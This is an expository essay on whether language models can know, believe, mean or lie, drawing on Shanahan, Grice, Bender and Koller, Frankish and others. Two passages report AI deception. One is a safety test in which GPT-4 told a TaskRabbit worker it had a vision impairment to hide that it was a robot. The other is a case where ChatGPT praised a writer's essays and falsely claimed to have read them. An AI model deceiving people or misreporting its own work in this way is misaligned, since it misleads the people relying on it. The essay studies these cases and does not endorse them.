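# Whether language models can know, believe or lie

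## How a language model produces an answer, and the words in dispute

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for each way the text might continue. Companies build chat products such as ChatGPT around language models, and people describe these products in the same words they use for one another, saying that the program knows some geography, believes that a certain bridge opened in 1932, or lied about a court case. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever true. People made these words for creatures that mean something by what they say, and it is an open question whether a language model means anything.

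People disagree partly about how language models work and partly about what something must be like to count as knowing or lying. How the models work is easier to explain, and much of the argument about these words depends on it.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Take the input "The country to the south of Rwanda is". A real vocabulary is very large, but suppose that only four tokens have any chance, and that the model gives "Burundi" 90%, "Tanzania" 6%, "Uganda" 3% and "Congo" 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

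The model's part ends with that list. Other software then picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, and the cycle repeats until there is a whole answer. Engineers call the rule for picking a decoding policy. The simplest policy always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random, often after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For the invented example this gives:

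| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 99.4% | 90% | 64.7% |
| Tanzania | 0.4% | 6% | 16.7% |
| Uganda | 0.1% | 3% | 11.8% |
| Congo | under 0.1% | 1% | 6.8% |

So the same model names a wrong country in fewer than one run in a hundred at the low setting, and in more than a third of runs at the high one. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) says that people tend to confuse what a model has learned with what it happens to produce in one run. The difference matters for the word "know" because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

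The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "Burundi", the penalty is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If it continues with "Tanzania", the penalty is −ln 0.06, or about 2.8. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the average penalty. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the model does not go on learning from the people who use it.

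The penalty depends on what the text contains, whether or not it is true. If most of the training text put Tanzania to the south of Rwanda, training would push the model towards "Tanzania". Prediction yields so many right answers because what people usually write about well-documented matters is mostly true.

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, considers three prompts in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a line about where Frodo Baggins returned once the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". A reader sees a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel, but the model is doing the same thing each time, giving a likely continuation. This describes the model's task, and people can still disagree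 about what sort of computation happens between input and output.

### Base model, chat system and agent

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and by itself it is not very good at conversation. Shanahan points out that a question followed directly by its answer may not be a very likely stretch of text. But plays and film scripts are full of questions and answers with the speakers' names in front. A developer can use this pattern by putting hidden text before whatever the user types. The hidden text introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, then gives a couple of sample questions with correct answers. The developer also adds the agent's name and a colon after the user's question. The most likely continuation is then the sort of reply that a knowledgeable agent in a script would give, and the user sees only that reply.

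Most products today rely on assistant training as well as hidden text. This training usually has two parts. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on selected pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences among responses, turn these into a reward signal, and adjust the model to make the kinds of response that score well more likely. Lin stresses that both parts change the same weights that hold whatever the model took from its first training, so assistant training is not a removable filter on top of a neutral core.

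Shanahan thinks assistant training doesn't change a great deal. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and the other half hates. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, with equal probability. After training with raters told to favour neutrality, it continues with something like "well-known politician". On his account, the model still produces likely words, but the likely words are now those that raters would approve of. That seems right, but raters can reward accuracy as well as good manners, and Shanahan himself grants that feedback can make answers more accurate and fabrication rarer. Assistant training can therefore let truth, or at least what raters take for truth, directly affect the model's weights.

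A chat system is a model with assistant training, running inside a program that takes turns with a user. An agent is a chat system whose software also treats some of the model's output as commands, such as a search or a database query, carries them out, and puts the results into the next input. Every step still involves next-token prediction, but the results can include information that was not in the model's weights.

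Given the Rwanda question, the base model may continue with "Burundi" or with another geography question, since quizzes are a common kind of text. The chat system will answer. The agent can look at a map first and use it to correct an earlier mistake. Someone who thinks that knowing a thing requires some means of checking it could reasonably deny that the base model knows the answer and be unsure about the agent. The question "does it know?" therefore needs to specify which system "it" is. Lin makes a similar complaint about the slogan that language models are "just autocomplete", which is accurate about how base models are trained but wrong as a full account of systems with tools attached.

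### Alice, Bob and BOT

Shanahan's paper also gives a simple example for testing each of the disputed words. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and he says, "I think it's Burundi." Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the reply "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda". Alice might then say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

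Shanahan thinks "knew" has a different sense in each case, mainly because BOT does not intend to inform Alice and does not share her world, though nobody would object to the remark in conversation. BOT is also about as simple as such a program can be, just a model with a hidden prompt, so a conclusion about BOT may not apply to an agent built in 2026.

The statement that Bob believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda relates a person, a claim, and the person's attitude to that claim. Philosophers call a mental state directed at a claim, or proposition, a propositional attitude. Bob could have other attitudes to the same claim, such as doubting it or hoping that it is true. Knowing and believing are propositional attitudes. Lying is an act, but on the usual definition it involves at least two such attitudes, a belief that the statement is false and an intention that the hearer believe it. The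 sentence "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" is not itself an attitude, and it can appear in an atlas without anyone believing it. Alice has a sentence from Bob and a sentence from BOT, and she wants to know whether there is an attitude behind each.

One way to deal with this is to postpone the question and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its output. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To take the stance towards BOT, Alice supposes that BOT wants to give correct answers and believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. She then works out what a rational agent with that belief and desire would do. Asked which country is north of Burundi, it would presumably say Rwanda. If BOT gives that answer, she has reason to keep the supposition, and if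 it says Kenya, she has reason to revise it. Some philosophers, the interpretationists, hold that being predictable enough in this way is all there is to having beliefs, but one can take the stance without holding that view. Shanahan observes that people say a phone thinks it is in the car park. This does no harm, because nobody then tells the phone to try harder. He worries that this safeguard is weaker with language models, because telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its results.

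Alice's remark, then, could be any of three quite different claims.

She may mean **literally** that BOT knew in the same sense as Bob, and then she should take the remark back if BOT turns out to lack something that knowing requires. When people ask whether something "really" knows, Shanahan takes the issue to be whether they would still want to use the word "knows" once they had found out more about the thing.

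She may mean "BOT knew" as **shorthand**, as with the phone. She could say the same thing with a longer explanation about training text and probabilities. Facts about minds cannot refute this use. It is a mistake only when it leads her to expect things that do not happen.

Or she may be using "know" as a **technical term** with a stipulated definition. A researcher might say that a model "knows" a fact when it gives the right answer to nine out of ten rewordings of the question. Counting BOT's right answers then settles whether it knows the fact in this sense. The count doesn't show whether BOT literally knows the fact without an argument that the definition captures what people ordinarily mean by "know".

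Each of these meanings is reasonable, but it is a mistake to collect evidence for one and then state the conclusion using another. For instance, a speaker might count a model's right answers and then tell the public, without further argument, that the model knows things as people do.

### Thermostats and G0034

Computer scientists disagreed about whether to ascribe beliefs to machines long before language models existed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

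McCarthy's notorious example was the thermostat. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and does nothing in between. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs to describe thermostats this way to understand them, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He did provoke the philosopher John Searle, who, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, called it his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer.

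McCarthy's provocation came with a serious proposal. He wrote B(s, p) for "the machine, when in state s, believes the sentence p", and listed what makes one way of defining B better than another. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and include some of their own obvious consequences. They should change for good reason, such as a new observation. The machine should generally do what it believes will achieve its goals. Fewer beliefs are better than more, which rules out ascribing any to stones. If the machine produces sentences that we can interpret as assertions, those sentences should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. This is a technical use of "believe", but McCarthy meant his conditions to match people's ordinary judgments about who believes what. Under the condition on assertions, BOT's printed sentence would count towards its believing that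 Burundi is south of Rwanda, but ascribing that belief would still have to meet the other conditions.

Three years earlier, Drew McDermott, also a computer scientist, had complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) about colleagues who named parts of their programs after mental powers. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown, and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the passage and finds the habit still common decades later. One of her examples is a remark by a lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo that it "thought it would win". She accepts that experts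 may intend such remarks as shorthand, but doubts that the public, or even the experts themselves, keep treating them that way.

McCarthy and McDermott disagree less than they seem to. Both expect anyone who applies a mental word to a machine to justify it. McCarthy's conditions concern what the machine does and how its states change, so naming a loop UNDERSTAND would not help show that it understands. The two differ over how much justification is needed. McCarthy required little, since his conditions allow even a thermostat to have beliefs.

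Language models add a complication that neither had to face in this form, because they produce English sentences themselves. McCarthy wrote the sentence "the room is too cold" for the thermostat, and he was careful to say that its structure belonged to our language and not to the thermostat's. BOT prints its own sentences, and with slightly different hidden text it might have printed "I think it's Burundi", word for word what Bob said. Renaming the parts of the program will not remove a mental word such as "think" from its output.

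Was BOT telling Alice anything, in the sense that Bob was? If it didn't intend to tell her anything, could its sentence still mean something or count as an assertion? What would BOT need in order to know that Burundi is south of Rwanda? Is its behaviour enough to show that it believes this, or would we have to find the belief inside the model, and what would count as finding it there? If BOT had printed "Tanzania", would that have been a lie, a hallucination, a confabulation, bullshit or a plain mistake, and how much does the right word depend on what caused the error? Would Alice expect something different of BOT's next answer if she had heard people use one of these words rather than another?

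## Communicative intent and whether a language model has it

When Bob said "I think it's Burundi", he was telling Alice something. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what that involves, arguing in 1957 that it depends on the effect the speaker intends to have on the hearer's mind. People who deny that BOT told Alice anything usually rely on a version of Grice's idea, often a simpler one.

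### Grice's conditions

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives a short statement of the account. Someone who informs a hearer of something says it with three intentions:

- **Effect:** the hearer should come to believe it.
- **Openness:** the hearer should recognise that the speaker intends this.
- **Trust:** the hearer should believe it because she recognises this.

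Grice thought that meaning something takes more than intending to have an effect on someone. If Bob leaves an atlas open at the right page where Alice will find it, he intends her to form a belief, but he hasn't told her anything, and he may hope she never realises that he put it there. If he hands her the atlas and points, he is open about what he is doing, but the map is what convinces her. When he just says "I think it's Burundi", she has only his word. He expects her to see that he wants her to believe it, and to take that as a reason for believing it.

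Alice may not be convinced, since Bob is often wrong. He has still told her, because the conditions concern only what he intends.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. The relation can be written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is something a person says or writes and i is what the person intends to achieve by it. "It's cold in here" might go with the intention of getting someone to shut a window. To understand an utterance is to work out i from e. Text used for training contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from such text alone, however much of it there is. Their argument grew out of a blog post, a response to it and a long quarrel on Twitter in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute.

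In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) retells the story, the imitation breaks down when a good answer requires connecting words to circumstances the octopus can't observe.

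A current chat system would probably give better advice than the octopus on fending off a bear with sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. This is evidence against using the octopus to predict what models would fail to do. It doesn't challenge Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, and they could say that any good advice came from the people who wrote the text.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reject the conclusion about understanding but concede that an octopus that was only a language model would have no incentive to answer anybody. It would produce output when prompted, and the person prompting it would supply the intent. They add that if understanding required a communicative purpose, a fully scripted chatbot might count as understanding more than a model that reads nearly as well as people do, which seems odd.

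Others reject the definition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that words get their meaning from the roles concepts play in inference, though Freire and colleagues doubt that this account fits how language models work. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, allows that intentions may be one source of meaning and suggests that models rely on another. Whether BOT's sentence means anything without an intention is a separate question from whether BOT has one.

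Another reply is that text reveals more about intent than Bender and Koller suppose. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can predict how a document continues more easily if it infers what the author was trying to do, and that models do represent such intents. Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, offers some recent evidence in *They Infer What You Meant*. Kwon trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) to detect whether a user who shares something wants recognition or an evaluation. The probes worked in all six models tested, from four families, and in the base models as well as the assistants. But three of the six failed to act on this information by default, so a user showing off a finished project might get a critique of the code.

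If this holds up, models can learn about intents from text. But a detective can work out what a forger intended without intending to deceive anyone. Andreas adds that these representations can steer a model's output as an agent's own intentions steer what the agent says. Even that may not be enough, because a novelist writing a character's warning has the character's intention in mind and chooses words to fit it, but isn't warning anyone.

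### Shanahan's argument about BOT

Shanahan cites Bender and Koller in saying that BOT has no communicative intent, but he takes no stand on their theory of meaning. He argues from what a speaker understands about the hearer. Bob understands that a person, Alice, asked the question, that she will hear his answer, and that it will affect what she believes. After many years together, he also knows what interests her and what she thinks of him. According to Shanahan, BOT has no idea that a person is asking or that anyone receives the answer, and Alice could not properly say that it does, even as shorthand. All of Grice's conditions mention a hearer, so if Shanahan is right, BOT cannot meet any of them.

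The hidden text that Shanahan imagines for BOT introduces "User, a human", so the model does receive the information that a human is asking. Shanahan therefore has to hold that having this information in the input is not the same as knowing it. That is plausible for BOT, but less obvious for a chat system that adjusts an explanation when the user mentions being nine years old.

He argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that confusing the two is a category mistake. For anyone who doubts this, he offers a nursery rhyme. One can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*. The example shows that knowing facts about word order is different from knowing facts about geography, but it doesn't show that a system which predicts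 words well knows no geography. Alice, for instance, knows where Burundi is and could also finish the sentence.

Shanahan argues that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from it. A person who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask someone who knows, or argue the matter out with someone else. A language model on its own can do none of this. Shanahan accepts that it stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech.

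He considers the objection that training might have produced mechanisms inside the model that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that no such mechanism could be sensitive to truth, because the model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. This seems too quick, because where the training text is mostly true, a mechanism that tracked the facts could help the model predict the text, and training would then favour that mechanism. But a bare model clearly lacks a way to find out, after training, that it was wrong.

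Shanahan considers several additions that would supply some of what a language model lacks. One example is a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its model to keep the predictions accurate. He grants that talk of belief becomes more compelling for the whole system, but not for the model in it. He still thinks the system is very unlike Alice, who shares a world and a way of life with other speakers.

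Images help less than one might expect. A system trained on pictures and captions may print "This is a picture of a dog" because the picture contains a kennel. He would be more comfortable with a system that checked its statements against the image and adjusted the model to avoid repeating the false ones.

His example of a system with a body is SayCan, a robot from 2022 that does household tasks. A language model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are feasible, and the robot takes the one with the best combined score. This connects the words to perception and action, but the model learned them from text, without talking to anyone, and the robot uses language for very little.

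Readers took all this to mean that a model merely predicts sequences and therefore can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he never meant that and regrets some of his phrasing. By "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" he means roughly that it isn't always appropriate to speak of belief when a model says something, even if it would be when a person says the same thing. He thinks the word originally applied to humans and other animals that find things out and then act differently. A person who is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chat system can't. As developers add images, tools and a body, there is gradually less need for caution about using the word.

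This view is easier to defend than the one his readers found in the earlier paper, but it settles less, because there is no set point on the scale at which "believes" becomes correct. An agent that looks things up is some way along the scale, but how far is a matter of judgement.

### "Only next-token prediction"

Many people hold the view that Shanahan disowns. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote his earlier sentences as a statement of it, and their reply is useful whether or not he holds it. They agree that models predict tokens but deny that this is all models do.

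They first argue that the same reduction would let us call a model a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words, since everything in it is arithmetic. They reject that description because training adjusts the numbers to get the next word right. But developers then train chat systems to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning these systems also answer questions.

A thing's function can change in this way, provided its makers develop it for the new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on this account it is still a water displacer because the company has not reworked the basic product for lubrication.

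They also argue that token prediction alone doesn't explain what a model can do. Take one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but the baseball model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and can't say how to whisk an egg. Explaining this requires describing the relations among words that each model has learned. They draw a comparison with biologists who tried to explain evolution by genes alone and found that they also needed to describe how genes work together in genomes and organisms.

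"It only predicts the next token" is a bad argument against communicative intent, because describing how a system assembles its sentences leaves open what else the system is doing. But Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim to have shown that models intend anything, and they leave aside whether models are sensitive to meaning. A thing can also have a function without intending to perform it. The function of a smoke alarm is to warn people, but nobody thinks it intends to warn them.

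### What would a model want?

Frankish adopts a form of interpretationism because he wants to be as generous to language models as he can. After asking ChatGPT about Balzac's wedding, he concluded that he could predict its replies only by supposing it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, so he credits it with that belief. But beliefs alone don't explain why anyone acts. If saying something is an act, the model must also want something.

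Frankish finds it implausible that a language model wants to inform people, because an interpreter should ascribe the desires that a system ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. Humans want to communicate because they are social creatures who depend on cooperation. But if the model has no communicative desires at all, it is hard to see why it would say anything, since people don't utter sentences just for the sake of it.

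Frankish compares a language model to a chess computer. To predict the computer's moves, people suppose that it wants to play chess, but they don't need to suppose that it enjoys winning. He proposes that a language model likewise wants to play a "chat game", in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and must produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. On this view, ChatGPT says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believes this and considers saying so a good move. It has a great many beliefs but only one goal, and its replies are moves in the game rather than assertions, advice or warnings.

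However, the chess computer is a problem for part of this argument, because it has no needs either and Frankish still grants it a desire. If training can give a system a desire to play a game, lack of needs can't by itself rule out a desire to inform. Frankish can still appeal to parsimony, since a desire to play the chat game already predicts everything that the richer desires would. He accepts that human talk alone might also fit the chat game, but he credits humans with richer desires because their talk is connected to so much else that they do.

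That distinguishes a person from the ChatGPT that Frankish tested better than it distinguishes a person from an AI agent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 had access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelance workers. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A desire to chat cooperatively does not predict that reply very well. We can predict it better by supposing that GPT-4 was trying to get the CAPTCHA solved, and therefore to give the worker a certain belief. But this is only one episode, humans had set the task, and the written reasoning may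 not accurately record what produced the lie, if it was one.

### Present systems against Grice's conditions

Fluent conversation is weak evidence of intention. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, worked by simple pattern-matching, but its users felt that they were talking with someone sympathetic. Bonard, in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, concludes that once people know how ELIZA works, they can see that it fooled them. He thinks language models are a more complicated case.

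A more useful test is whether something in the system plays the role that intention plays in Bob. For the **effect** condition, the system would have to keep track of what Alice believes, choose words because they will change her beliefs, and try different words if they don't. An agent could plausibly do this. If it is instructed to make sure Alice learns the answer, it can check a map, tell her, ask a question to see whether she has understood, and explain again if she says "Tanzania".

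Adapting to the reader is not enough by itself for communicative intent. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss Amanda Guinzburg, a writer who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT praised the essays warmly and claimed to be reading every word, but it had not retrieved them. Stone and Stojnić connect this to training on the preferences of human raters, who often like agreeable answers. The replies suited what Guinzburg presumably hoped to hear, and one can explain this without supposing that anything in the system aimed to influence her beliefs.

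A receptionist may tell visitors where the lift is only because her employer wants her to, but she still intends them to know. The usual objection to attributing communicative intent to a language-model agent is that someone else gave it its goal. That objection works only if the agent, unlike the receptionist, has no reasons of its own for doing its job.

**Openness** is harder to establish. A system can help Alice see that its output is an answer, for example by telling her "I meant that literally" when she takes it for a joke. But stock phrases can have the same effect, just as a form letter can open with "We are writing to inform you" when no one has written to anyone in particular. Kwon's probes do not help here because they concern what the user intends. The relevant evidence would show that a model represents what the user thinks the model is doing, and that this changes what it says.

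It is harder still to show that a system intends to rely on trust. When an agent adds a link to a map, it does what Bob did with the atlas, and Alice needn't take its word. So a system that shows its evidence gives her better grounds for belief but depends less on the trust that Grice described. A better sign of this intention would be a system that gave a bare answer to someone who trusted it and added the map for someone who didn't. Even that wouldn't show that it intended her trust to be the reason for her belief.

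Some people would deny that a system had intentions even if it did all of this. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) list further things one might demand, such as consciousness, goals of its own or some representation of itself. Their own topic is a more modest intention, to use a name as other speakers do, and they leave open whether models have even that. They also warn against holding models to a higher standard than ordinary speakers such as children. The warning applies to Grice's conditions too, since few people who name a country think explicitly about the hearer recognising their intention.

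Philosophers disagree about whether language models have communicative intentions. Freire and colleagues report that Carlos Montemayor thinks models, or at least GPT-3, have none, because they lack communicative goals and take no part in joint activity. Nuhu Osman Attah thinks they have intentions in a weak sense that depends on how many choices a system has. That sense may be too weak, since a music player on shuffle also has many choices. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in current systems. It seems that some agents could meet the effect condition in function, that openness and trust are largely untested, and that no test of function will satisfy someone who thinks intentions require consciousness.

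### Which words depend on communicative intent

A dog that runs to the kitchen when it is thirsty presumably believes that its water is there, but it does not intend to make anyone else believe this by getting them to recognise that it wants them to. People just as readily credit a baby with a belief when it looks for a toy under a blanket. Frankish and Shanahan both allow that animals can have beliefs. If so, a creature can have beliefs, and on most views knowledge, without any communicative intentions.

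Communicative intent depends on belief. To intend that Alice believe something on his word, Bob must already have beliefs about Alice. A system with communicative intent would therefore have some beliefs, but a system without it might still have many. Shanahan's denial that BOT *believes* anything rests on his claim about correction by a world. His remarks about the hearer could be entirely right without supporting that denial.

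If BOT has no intentions about Alice's beliefs, it cannot lie to her on the usual definition of lying, whatever it prints. The same is true of asserting if assertion must meet Grice's conditions. Some philosophers, however, explain assertion by the responsibility a speaker takes on rather than by the speaker's intentions.

A lack of communicative intent bears indirectly on whether a language model knows or believes anything, because it affects what we can infer from the model's sentences. Alice normally treats Bob's sentence as a sign of what he believes because she assumes he is trying to tell her what he thinks. If BOT isn't trying to tell her anything, she can't make that assumption about "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda", and she needs some other reason to think BOT believes it.

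## Whether output can mean or assert anything without a speaker's intention

A sentence can mean something that its speaker does not. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants a patient to have her medicine at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which stopped an hour ago, and tells the nurse to give it "in two hours". The nurse who gives it at seven has followed the instruction, although the doctor meant six. So even if BOT means nothing by "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda", the sentence it prints may still mean that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda, though this doesn't settle whether anyone has asserted it.

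### The argument that output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the sentence means anything. They argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. So the output of language models has no literal meaning.

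The case for (1) starts with ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. But if her listeners' natural interpretation determined the meaning, she would have said something true, so they conclude that her intention helps determine it.

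Most words are not ambiguous in the way "bat" is, so the case for requiring a speaker's intention needs a more general argument. "There is something in the boot" may be about the back of a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. On this view, the speaker's intention settles which variety she is speaking. Any string of sounds or marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so every word needs an intention of this kind. But intention isn't enough by itself. In Toronto, Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

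Sita doesn't need to think about language to have this intention. It may consist simply in a thought about the animal leading her to say "bat", which a child can manage. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing in a model plays the same role. The model receives text as numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number and the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Engineers can train the same kind of program on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as language. Training teaches the model only to predict tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about tokens, not bats.

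The claim about vectors is true only of the model's first step. The model then adjusts each token's vector according to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain how training pushes the vector for "racket" one way when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way near "din" and "banging", and they cite strong evidence that models do separate such senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that separating two patterns of use is not the same as having a thought about an animal. That's fair, but then their argument rests on a general claim about what models can represent, which the facts about tokens do little to support. The point about proteins seems no stronger, since nerve signals don't come labelled as sights or sounds either.

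Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from a chatbot's output even if it means nothing. They compare the output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by will read the trail as English anyway, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader finds there "ersatz meaning". Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. On this view, nothing makes "bat" refer to the animal, but the user will read it that way because the answer would be irrelevant and false if it were about a baseball bat. The user ends up with a true belief, although no one has testified to anything.

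This can't be the whole explanation. Chatbots are useful because their output is so often true when read as English, and that is not an accident. Someone who read ant trails as English would learn little from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this difference, but it makes the ant a poor comparison.

### Words that already have a meaning

One reply is that words already have meanings because of how other people use them. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. In fact Gödel proved it. Lucy has no other beliefs about Peano, but she has still said something false about him, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. A model's words also come from people, since its training text consists of words with long histories of use, not just shapes.

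Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer by citing the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, but reply that it must be very minimal if ordinary speakers have it.

In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed an account of reference that does not require a speaker's intention, in which a name can refer to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has just one vector for "Muhammad". If the main source is a famous boxer, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. Here they again overlook how the model uses context. Their better objection is that everything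 has causes, but most things do not represent their causes.

Stone and Stojnić reject (1) for people as well as machines. Suppose someone trying to say "cats" says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. The statement is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz, but the speaker didn't intend to use the word "rats" at all, let alone with its usual meaning.

On one account, people choose words by a largely unconscious process in which items in a mental dictionary compete, and the winning item determines which word the speaker has used. That item is linked through a chain of speakers to whoever coined the word, and convention supplies its meaning. Models learn their words from text written by people and select them by a broadly similar process, so on this account their words have the usual meanings too. A chess program likewise makes real chess moves without intending to follow the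 rules.

This account also gives the right result for Sita, because the word she selected was the one for the animal. So the "bat" example doesn't favor either view, but the slip of the tongue is evidence against the idea that each word needs its own intention. However, people who make such slips are still trying to speak English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could require only that more general intention and still say that models lack it. The comparison with chess is a stronger objection to this weaker requirement than the slip is.

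Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that without an intention there is no fact about which one it is. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of discourse settle such cases. They point to the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it odd and take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher is available and makes much more sense. This suggests that the rules can overrule an obvious intention, but not that they always pick out one reading, and they don't seem to in the sentence about the glasses. If so, some of a model's sentences have no settled meaning. "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" would not be one of them, because it has no pronouns.

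### Names that a model makes up

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) discusses the view that models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs or intentions. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into a faulty machine. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, because it depends on what the biographer meant.

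Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Suppose a program picks words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word has a meaning but the whole sentence does not, since only luck put the words together. By contrast, a language model produces intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. They conclude that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the training text.

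Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is not sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community whose language looks just like English but means something very different. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights and produce the same sentences as one trained on ours. But a photocopier is not sensitive to meaning either, since it would make the same marks from that community's books as from ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their stronger argument is that a copier keeps the text as its author wrote it, which a model usually does not.

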